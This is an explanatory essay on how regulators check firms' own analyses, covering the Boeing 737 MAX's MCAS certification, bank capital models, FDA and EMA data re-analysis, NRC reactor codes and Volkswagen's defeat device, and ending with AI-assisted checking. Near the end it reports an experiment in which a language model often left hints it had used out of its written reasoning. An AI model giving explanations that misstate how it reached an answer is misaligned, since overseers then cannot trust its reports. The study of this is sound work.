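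Delegation lets regulators draw on a manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft far better than an official could, and most aviation authorities use it. The American system also had a very good record, and by 2019 only one airline passenger had died in a US accident in more than ten years. That figure comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the review brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how the FAA had certified the model.

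The team did not object to delegation as long as the FAA stayed closely involved. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, some with limited experience, and two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme. The inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people this oversight needed.

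### A small system that grew

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled and might have caused it to break the FAA's rules on handling in tight turns at high speed, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

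In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff.

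Boeing had earlier built a version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker, with safeguards that the MAX lacked:

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements of the stabiliser | One per activation | Repeated |
| How the pilot stops it | Pulls back on the controls | Recognises the fault and follows a separate procedure |

On the MAX, therefore, a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. This happened in both crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

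### Four seconds

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed a pilot would respond within four seconds, taking one second to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to correct. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

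Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this result several times in internal documents from 2015. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing never shared it with the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance, which the agency had written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, and traced the three-second reaction time it includes back to at least 1968. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for problems the pilots expected. An FAA engineer who checked Boeing's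 assumption against the agency's guidance would have found that they matched.

The assessment also contained a questionable calculation. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, it multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its operating range:

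10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

With the 1 in 1,000 factor, the system itself could fail once in 10,000 and still pass, which is a thousand times the failure rate allowed without the factor. The review team said this was not a standard industry approach, because the figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests.

The arithmetic was right, so recomputing the result would not have exposed either problem. A reviewer would have had to ask where the four seconds and the 1 in 1,000 came from and whether they suited this system. That takes knowledge of how pilots behave, and the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in the subject.

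### What Boeing told the FAA

The FAA originally meant to check the most important documents itself. In April 2015 it decided to retain approval of the stabiliser's safety assessment, which covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it accepted a revised version and handed the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of another safety assessment covering MCAS because some information needed correcting, but at the same time it let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans (87%), up from about 40% at the start of the project.

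The FAA made these choices without clearly understanding MCAS. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which arrived too late to influence the design. Important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents, and other details were scattered among several documents that went to separate groups at the agency. FAA staff write an "issue paper" when a design raises an unusual question. They wrote 88 for the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS.

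Some of this was deliberate. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Transportation Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

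Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the expanded system many times and that FAA staff had seen it operate during test flights. The committee accepted that the FAA had received some of this information. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. The rules were therefore inadequate, because documents that met them did not give the FAA enough information to assess the system properly.

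The committee's report is partisan and harsher on both Boeing and the FAA than the international team was. But the two inquiries agree that documents were scattered, plans were out of date and the FAA had limited knowledge of MCAS.

It is less certain that a better-staffed FAA would have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS. Engineers who knew the details would probably have written an issue paper on this new use of the stabiliser, which could have revealed that the stabiliser might overpower the pilot's other controls. This is plausible, but the team could not test it, and the same engineers would have been working with the four-second guidance.

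The more general problem is that the FAA relied on Boeing's account of the aircraft to decide what to delegate. A regulator can sensibly concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, but it needs a way to identify those things without depending on the applicant.

### Engineers who asked the right question

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who also had authority to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another Boeing employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Both crashes showed that this was wrong. A meeting later that month concluded that the system did not need to be redesigned.

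Delegation therefore put a knowledgeable person in the right position, but the concern did not change the design. Under Boeing's procedures, members of its delegated unit had to try to resolve difficulties within the unit before going to the FAA. They could contact FAA engineers directly only with technical questions about how to show compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on these employees and recommended that they be able to talk to the FAA's engineers without fear of punishment.

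### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address specific failures in the MAX case. The FAA may no longer delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf.

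A law cannot supply the people to do this work or make employees willing to speak up. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit published two months after the law passed, reported that it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's delegated unit. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to better protect its members, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance over pay.

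Boeing has since regained some of the powers it lost, though these cover airworthiness certificates and not design approval. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it was concerned about production quality. The FAA (2025) announced that Boeing and the agency would issue certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025. On 20 July 2026, Boeing resumed issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that its inspectors and Boeing's had reported comparable findings on production quality over eight months.

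Having the FAA and Boeing certify aircraft in alternating weeks was a good idea because it let the FAA compare its own work directly with Boeing's. Few agencies have a similar comparison for their AI tools. But the two teams certified different aircraft, so the comparison would not reveal a defect that both tended to miss. The FAA could have found such defects more easily by having both teams independently inspect some of the same aircraft. It also announced the result without publishing the figures.

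The FAA expects its inspectors to use the time saved to look for defects earlier in production. Meanwhile, Boeing is building more aircraft. The FAA limited production to 38 a month after a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

The FAA has kept more of the work on new designs. It approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after nearly a decade of review. According to FAA (2026), the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas in which it had known too little about MCAS. It approved the larger MAX 10 on 20 October (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). These approvals show that the agency could take back part of the analysis, but not how much it did itself and how much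 it only reviewed. It is too early to judge the results from the aircraft's safety record.

### How banks came to calculate their own requirements

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, agreed that banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Banks calculated this total by multiplying each loan by a fixed risk weight and adding up the results. The weight for a loan to a company was 100%, whether the company was sound or close to failure. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to weaker companies without having to hold more capital.

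The committee's answer was to use the banks' own knowledge. From 1996 it let them use internal models to estimate the risk of their trading, and in 2004 it extended this to loans. Supervisors have to approve the models. For a mortgage, the bank estimates two numbers: PD, the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and LGD, the share of the loan the bank would lose in that case. The international formula then gives the capital required per euro lent:

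K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ is its inverse. The term that begins with N gives the share of loans that would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. The formula subtracts the defaults of an ordinary year, because the bank should cover those from its income. The 0.15 reflects how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time.

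Suppose that a bank has €100 million of mortgages and expects to lose 20% of any loan that defaults. Its requirement depends heavily on its own estimate of the default rate:

| Bank's estimate of yearly defaults | Defaults in the very bad year | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.0% | €2.0 million |
| 0.5% | 6.7% | €1.2 million |

Halving the estimated default rate cuts the capital requirement by more than a third, so the bank has a reason to prefer the lower figure. A supervisor can easily check the formula, but the estimate is much harder to test. In a portfolio of 1,000 loans, the lower estimate means five defaults a year and the higher one means ten, and either could look right after several good years in a row. For loans to large companies, which seldom default, the data provide even weaker evidence.

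### Identical portfolios, different answers

After the 2008 financial crisis, investors and supervisors doubted whether banks' figures were comparable. The Basel Committee tested this by having different banks calculate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. Fifteen banks took part in the trading exercise, which the Committee published in January 2013. For the most diversified portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million at one bank to about €34 million at another. Part of the gap arose because some supervisors applied stricter multipliers to their banks' results, but much of it came from the banks' own modelling choices.

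The committee did a similar exercise for loans later that year, with 32 banks. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences could move the ratio up or down by as much as 2 percentage points, although most of the banks were within 1 point. The committee attributed up to three-quarters of the wide variation in average risk weights between banks to real differences in what the banks owned, and the rest to differences in banks' and supervisors' practices.

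These exercises are an effective way to check a model and take few resources. A supervisor who looks at only one bank's model may find every choice in it reasonable. Comparing 15 answers to the same question shows how much those choices matter and which banks are outliers. European supervisors now repeat these exercises every year.

But the exercises can't show which bank is right. The bank that reported €13 million may have had the best model. And if all 15 had relied on the same few calm years of market data, they might have agreed closely on a figure that was far too low.

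### The European Central Bank's review

To find out why models differ, regulators need people who can inspect them. The European Central Bank (ECB) became the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited many models that national authorities had approved. In its targeted review of internal models between 2016 and 2021, its teams made 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and examined the models' data, methods and validation by the banks themselves.

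The review produced more than 5,800 findings, which the banks had to address. It raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the models it covered by about 12%, or €275 billion. At the minimum capital requirement of 8%, that increase requires another €22 billion of capital.

The ECB also wanted to make practice more uniform across countries, so some banks had to change methods that their former supervisor had accepted. The increase therefore does not measure how far banks had cheated. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using internal models once they had fixed the problems. But the number of findings suggests that the original approvals had missed a lot, or that the models had deteriorated since. The review took about five years, even though the ECB had the legal power to demand the data and send people into the banks.

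### A limit on what models can save

In 2017, the Basel Committee added a further safeguard, the output floor, which does not depend on finding errors. A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standard method, with weights set by regulators, would give. If a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method and €50 billion by its own models, it has to use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital from €4 billion to €5.8 billion.

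The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025. The floor rises to 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some kinds of loans after that.

The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, whether through an honest mistake, a shortage of data or manipulation, and gives banks less incentive to produce one. But it partly brings back the problem with the 1988 rules. A bank with exceptionally safe loans cannot reduce its capital requirement below the floor, so it has less reason to prefer such loans. The standard weights can also be wrong, in which case the floor protects against the wrong risks.

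### Effective challenge

US supervisors have also relied on banks to check their own models, through a principle called effective challenge. It was central to guidance that the Federal Reserve and another banking agency issued in 2011. All three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 but kept the principle. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need knowledge of the subject, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

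An expert who can only comment on an analysis provides much less protection than one who can stop it from going forward. The Boeing engineer who asked about the single sensor had the relevant knowledge, but the question did not lead to a second sensor.

Effective challenge gives the supervisor useful material to inspect, such as a record of the experts' objections and what the bank did about them. It is not independent verification by the regulator, because the experts usually work for the bank or under contract to it. The supervisor still needs people who can tell a serious objection from a routine one.

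The new guidance is less demanding than its predecessor. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a booklet on model risk from the Comptroller's Handbook, which examiners use.

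Supporters can reasonably argue that the old approach led banks to spend as much effort documenting trivial models as important ones. Under the new guidance, banks should apply more rigour to models that affect more money or more important decisions. It is too early to know whether the change will weaken checking, because that depends on how banks use their new freedom.

The most important part of the guidance for AI is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover traditional statistical models and older kinds of AI. A bank that estimates defaults with a statistical model therefore has detailed advice on how to challenge it, but if the bank uses a language model to write the assessment of a borrower, the agencies say only that its general risk management should guide the controls. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk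 Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, which may lead to guidance later.

### What carries over to AI

The MAX case suggests a risk in using AI summaries to decide what to check. The FAA paid little attention to MCAS partly because Boeing had described it as an extension of an older system. If an applicant describes a new feature in the same way, an AI summary will probably repeat the description, and the agency may assign the feature to a junior reviewer or not review it at all. Besides doing the random checks suggested earlier, staff could compare the new design with the old one before reading the applicant's account of the differences.

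Regulators could adapt a test used in banking. An agency could write a fictitious submission with known errors, give it to every AI tool that applicants or its own staff use, and compare the results. Unlike in the bank exercises, the agency would know the correct answers, so it could also detect errors that all the tools miss. The agency would have to use new errors each time, because suppliers could otherwise train their tools on the old ones.

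A nuclear regulator can apply a counterpart to the output floor by requiring a fixed safety margin that no analysis may reduce, however convincing. This works well for quantities such as temperature or pressure. It helps much less in judging whether a list of possible accidents is complete, because nobody can set a minimum for hazards that the analysis has not considered.

Some of the methods that worked on engineers and bank models work less well on language models. An FAA official who doubted the four-second figure could have asked the Boeing engineer where it came from, what else the team had considered and whether anybody had objected. The engineer might have been mistaken or evasive, but would have remembered events that were not in the documents. A language model can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic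 researchers put hints in test questions and looked for cases in which a model had used them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases. Newer models may report their reasoning more accurately, but a regulator would need evidence of that before relying on their explanations.

People also give reasons that are not their real ones, and the Boeing employee who said that MCAS would shut down was wrong. But a regulator can hold a person responsible for a false answer and can question colleagues who were in the same meeting. The regulator can also question the engineers who signed an AI draft, but if they only edited the text, there may be nobody who can explain the choices in it.

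A bank's model is easier to examine than a language model. It gives the same number each time it runs on the same data, and a supervisor can change one assumption and see how the capital requirement changes. A regulator can rerun a language model only if the applicant has kept the instructions and source documents and the supplier still offers the same version. Even then, the answer may vary between runs. An applicant could therefore generate the same analysis 20 times and submit the most favourable version, a temptation familiar to banks. The regulator would see only the submitted version and have no reason to suspect that others existed.

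Rerunning the model is still worthwhile because it can test an explanation. Suppose an AI-written analysis concludes that a reactor's cooling is adequate and cites the pump capacity as the reason. The regulator can halve the capacity in the source documents and run the model again several times. If the conclusion stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the pump capacity. This test requires the applicant's records and access to the model, so the regulator has to ask for both before the applicant starts writing.

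## Where have regulators kept the means to redo the analysis?

Some regulators depend less on a firm's own calculations than the FAA did with MCAS. The FDA receives data on every patient in a drug trial and can redo the analysis. The NRC has its own software for simulating reactor accidents. US environmental agencies have laboratories that can test cars, and they used them to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating after outside researchers had raised concerns.

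### Patient data at the FDA

For trials that began after 17 December 2016, companies must send the FDA their data in standard electronic formats. One set of files records data on each patient, such as doses, laboratory results and side effects. Another arranges the same information for analysis and shows, for example, which patients the company counted as responding to the drug. Because every company uses the same layout, an FDA statistician can reuse programs from one application to the next and trace a figure in the second set back to the first.

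Redoing the analysis from the files is a strong protection against errors in AI-written text, because a statistician will get the right figure even if the text is wrong. It doesn't protect against errors in the files themselves, so the FDA also inspects trial sites.

Reviewers can also ask questions that the company did not. According to the handbook *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a physician whose re-analysis differs from the company's is likely to ask the review team's statistician for a statistical re-analysis.

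PROMETRIKA's *A tale of two clinical programs*, a blog post from a company that sells trial services, discusses Amgen's application for full approval of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug that the FDA had approved provisionally. In Amgen's trial, the cancer typically took 5.6 months to worsen on sotorasib and 4.5 months on docetaxel, an older chemotherapy. Doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. FDA reviewers found that 23 of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel never took it, compared with 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib, and they saw signs that some doctors had judged the two groups differently. At an FDA advisory meeting in October 2023, the advisers voted 10 to 2 that the result could not be reliably interpreted. That December, the FDA refused full approval and asked for another trial, although the drug stayed on the market under its provisional approval.

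The reviewers needed the individual records to see who had dropped out and when. Recomputing Amgen's figures would not have revealed the problem, because the arithmetic was right.

The FDA's findings matter to companies because it often refuses to approve new drugs. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them when the company first applied and eventually approved 73.5%. These figures don't show how many refusals came from re-analysis.

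The FDA charges for the review as a whole, so the cost of the re-analysis is hard to separate out. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year, a small sum compared with the cost of the trials. The FDA still had this arrangement in 2026, but the arrangement depends on statisticians and physicians having time to use the data, and the agency has many vacancies.

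Outsiders see only part of this work. RAPS reports that a group of researchers wants regulators to publish their evaluations of primary trial data in academic outlets, mainly to help doctors choose treatments. Publication would also let other statisticians check the regulator and show roughly how often re-analysis changes anything.

### Europe's pilot with raw data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has long relied mainly on drug companies' own analyses. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* explains that companies send clinical summaries, or lists of individual patients' data as PDF files, which reviewers can't easily reanalyse. In July 2022, the agency launched a pilot to find out whether it should receive the data in a form that reviewers can analyse.

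European law already allowed regulators to request clinical study data, but using it was harder. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report on the first five applications, found that the national agencies that assess medicines with EMA had too few people with skills in statistical programming, biostatistics and modelling how drugs act in the body. The agencies also had limited knowledge of the standard formats and differed in which software they preferred.

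The pilot tried to compare having the analyses done by national assessors, EMA's own staff or a contractor. By the end of 2023, the assessors and the contractor had carried out analyses, but EMA's staff had not. According to Psarelli, in *Submission of individual patient data from clinical trials*, the contractor was the Danish medicines agency, so the skills existed in Europe but were unevenly spread.

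Of the participants who answered a survey, 83% saw some added value in having the data, and 93% saw value in using it to choose trial sites for inspection. They said they could answer some of their own questions without going back to the company. They found the data most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweighed their risks. The additional work showed no sign of harming the assessments.

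These results are encouraging but weak. The survey covered five applications, and the interim report names no medicine for which the data changed the decision. Participation was voluntary for companies and assessors, so a company that feared what a re-analysis would reveal could stay out.

Ten applications had joined EMA's clinical study data pilot by June 2025 (Psarelli, 2025, *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot*), and EMA has extended it until further notice. The European Commission's proposed reform of medicines law may eventually require companies to send the data with every new application, but Psarelli estimated that the new law would not take effect until 2028 or later. The FDA and EMA therefore often judge the same drug with very different means of checking it. Closing the gap would cost companies little, since EMA generally accepts the data packages they prepare for other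 regulators. European agencies would bear most of the cost because they would have to hire and train people.

### The NRC's own reactor codes

The NRC can't repeat an accident, so it checks an applicant's simulations by running its own, in the confirmatory analyses described earlier. According to the NRC, its simulation codes feed into one another. SCALE and PARCS calculate the reactor's power and the heat the fuel keeps producing after shutdown. FAST calculates the temperature and deformation of the fuel before the accident begins. TRACE, the loss-of-coolant code, starts from these results. For a severe accident, MELCOR estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and another program converts that into radiation doses. Staff also vary the inputs to learn which ones matter most, and this helps them decide what to examine closely in the rest of the application.

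The NRC runs these calculations only in selected cases, for instance to check an applicant's account of how a component would respond in an accident. Applicants pay for much of the review by the hour. In 2025 the NRC's full rate was $318 an hour, and that October it introduced a reduced rate of $148 for some work on advanced reactors. An analysis that took 500 hours would cost an applicant $159,000 at the full rate or $74,000 at the reduced rate. The NRC also has to maintain the codes and train people to use them between applications, when there may be no applicant to bill.

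The agency says the codes have supported its decisions for decades but does not identify a licence that one of them changed. This is partly because staff take any significant disagreement back to the applicant, who may correct the analysis or alter the design, and the final decision then rests on the corrected application. The claim that confirmatory analysis improves decisions is therefore plausible but less well documented than the FDA's refusals.

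New reactor designs make independent analysis harder because TRACE and most of the other codes were built for water-cooled reactors, while many companies now want to use gas, liquid metal or molten salt as the coolant. *NRC Readiness for Advanced Reactor Independent Analysis* (Bajorek, 2024) lists physical effects that the older codes did not model well, such as molten salt solidifying inside the plant. The NRC filled many of these gaps with codes from the Department of Energy, including BISON for fuel and SAM for coolant. Bajorek, an NRC adviser, considered the agency ready to analyse small modular reactors independently, but the slides also list validating the codes against experiments and working out the uncertainty in their results as unfinished work.

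Sharing codes is sensible because few organisations can write them, but the NRC's independent result may then contain the same error as an analysis the applicant or the Energy Department ran with the same code. This risk became more important in October 2026.

### Reusing data from other departments

On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already authorised and tested as demonstrations. A company seeking a commercial licence for such a design can cite the earlier authorisation as evidence that its safety features work. The company must show how the earlier work satisfies NRC regulations and address any changes in the design, the site or the safety assumptions.

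The rule follows a presidential order of May 2025, under which the NRC should look only at new risks in these designs, not those the other departments have already addressed. In its April proposal, the NRC (2026) expected not to need to repeat technical reviews those departments had already done, where the scope was the same. It could not estimate how much this would save.

The proposal drew nearly 140 separate comments. Supporters, who thought the usual route slow and expensive, included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Both companies have projects in the Energy Department's programme, so they could benefit directly.

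Beyond Nuclear (2026), an anti-nuclear group, and twelve other organisations argued that the proposal changed the safety standard and violated the Atomic Energy Act. The proposal had listed an earlier authorisation as a third option alongside the two existing ways of showing that a new design is safe, so a company choosing it might have escaped the requirements of the other two. The final rule closes much of that gap by putting the new option in a separate paragraph and making clear that the company must still meet the existing requirement. The NRC said that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review".

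Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the NRC must make its own safety judgements and not copy those of other agencies. He considers the NRC's procedures far more rigorous and open than those of the two departments. NRC chairman Ho Nieh replied that the rule "is not a shortcut" and that reviews could be more stringent on the effects of severe accidents and natural hazards such as earthquakes.

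Some supporters of nuclear power also wanted firmer limits. The Breakthrough Institute's *Shared Data, Independent Review* points out that companies could already submit such data, and asks the NRC not to presume it sufficient just because of where it came from. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also wanted the rule to visibly reinforce the NRC's independence.

The Breakthrough Institute makes the stronger argument because it separates data from conclusions. The rule allows companies to cite both from the Energy Department. If the department has measured how a new fuel behaves at 1,200°C, repeating the experiment would take years, and the NRC rarely repeated applicants' experiments before. NRC staff can still put the measurements into their own computer codes and reach their own result. But if they accept the department's conclusion that the fuel is safe, they have not verified anything.

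Nieh told senators in May that the NRC would not recreate the department's fuel tests but would examine the results against its own requirements. However, he did not directly answer questions about how staff would judge whether the data were valid, FedScoop reports. Guidance that took effect on 23 November covers only selected areas of the requirements, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

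The codes are unaffected, but staff may use them less often, because a manager who must approve a confirmatory analysis may see less need for one if another department has already reviewed the same system. The NRC could address this concern by publishing how many such analyses it runs on these applications and how many hours they take.

### Volkswagen on the road

Car regulators have an advantage over both agencies because they can measure the finished product. They still missed Volkswagen's cheating for years.

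US law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit. Manufacturers usually run the certification tests and report the results, and the EPA repeats some of them. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls down only on the road. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had run.

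In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test three diesel cars in normal driving. The researchers fitted portable instruments to the exhausts and drove one car from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly within the limit. Both Volkswagens met the standard in the California Air Resources Board's own laboratory. The state could measure emissions independently, but it followed the standard test procedure, which the cars' software detected and responded to by lowering emissions.

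California and the EPA began asking questions in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. In May 2015 California tested updated cars on the road, and they still polluted too much. State engineers then changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the cycle, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen had no convincing explanation. The two agencies told the company that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it gave one, and in September 2015 it admitted to using the software.

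The EPA then announced that it would add tests that manufacturers could not predict, and this time the regulators found the cheating themselves. Within weeks, the EPA's laboratory in Michigan, together with laboratories in California and Canada, used such tests to find a different device in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche engines. The standard test began with phases lasting 1,370 seconds, and one second after that the software switched to a setting in which emissions reached up to nine times the limit.

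### Why Europe had not caught it

About 8.5 million of the 11 million affected cars were in the European Union, but the case first became public in the United States. In Europe, a manufacturer could choose which country's authority approved a new model, and that approval was valid throughout the EU. A testing company paid by the manufacturer ran or witnessed the laboratory test, often at the manufacturer's site and on a pre-production car. National authorities seldom retested cars that were already in use.

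European regulators could measure diesel emissions themselves. In 2011, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published road measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limits allowed. Officials treated this mainly as a weakness of the laboratory test, which was gentler than real driving, and worked on a better test that became compulsory for new models only in 2017. National authorities could withdraw a model's approval, but the Commission could not. A European Parliament inquiry later found that no national authority had searched for illegal software before the scandal, although EU law had banned it.

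The EU has since changed the law to require national authorities, from September 2020, to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in their country the year before. The Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. In the United States, the Clean Air Act lets the EPA retest cars, but the agency largely decides how many surprise tests to run, so it could cut them back without much public notice.

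### What the successful checks had in common

Tools, trained staff, the power to refuse approval and access to data are each of little use without the others. European medicines regulators could demand patient data but had too few people to analyse it. The Joint Research Centre had data, instruments and experts, but no power over approvals. By contrast, the FDA could withhold full approval from sotorasib, and California and the EPA could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market. Volkswagen put off answering questions for more than a year and confessed only when the agencies threatened to block its next models.

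Staff also need regular practice, including in departing from the usual procedure. California's engineers could design a new test because testing cars was their daily work. An agency that hires a contractor for each analysis may get the calculation it ordered, but according to EMA's interim report, contractors can be less flexible if the agency fixes the tasks and deadlines in advance. Reviewers need that flexibility to follow up promptly when they notice something odd partway through.

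The agencies differ most in how much they still rely on information from the firm. Emissions laboratories collect new data, so a false claim in the manufacturer's paperwork can't affect their measurements. The FDA starts from data that the company collected, and the NRC starts from a design that the applicant described and sometimes from another department's experiments. Neither agency can easily replace this information with its own tests, because a new drug trial may take years and would expose more patients to a treatment that might not work, and nobody can deliberately melt down a reactor to test it.

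Road-testing a few cars is cheap, so a regulator can pay for its own measurements when a product is easy to obtain and quick to test. For products that are hard to obtain or slow to test, recomputing results from the firm's data costs far less than a new trial, and doing so exposed the weakness in Amgen's evidence. The case for outside researchers is strongest for products that anybody can buy or rent. West Virginia University could rent a Passat, but it could not have obtained Amgen's patient records or a reactor design without the owner's consent.

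## Can AI do the checking?

Recomputing a company's results takes a specialist's time, so agencies do it for only some claims. With AI, an agency that currently has time to recompute one submission in twenty might be able to recompute them all. Small regulators could gain the most. A national medicines agency with no statistical programmers could run the same analyses as a large drug company, if the company had to hand over its data.

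The likely cost supports this hope. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) estimate that using AI to resolve one of the NRC's formal questions to an applicant costs between $5 and $400 in computing. At the NRC's full hourly rate, $400 buys about 75 minutes of staff time.

An imperfect AI check can also be useful. Suppose a submission reports 1,000 results and 10 of them are wrong. Staff who recompute 50 results at random will probably find none of the errors. An AI tool that recomputes all 1,000 and gets 93% right will produce about 80 results that differ from the company's, roughly 70 of them because of the tool's own mistakes. Staff can check those 80 by hand and find nearly all the company's errors, as long as the tool doesn't make the same mistakes as the company.

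### How anyone could confirm the answer

Whether this works depends on the task, and above all on how easily somebody can confirm what the AI reports.

| Task | What confirms the AI's answer | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that software has some property | A proof checker | The property may be the wrong one to prove |
| Recomputing a result | Reading the AI's program and running it again | The data and the choice of method |
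| Tracing a figure or citation | Opening the source | Relevant sources that nobody cited |
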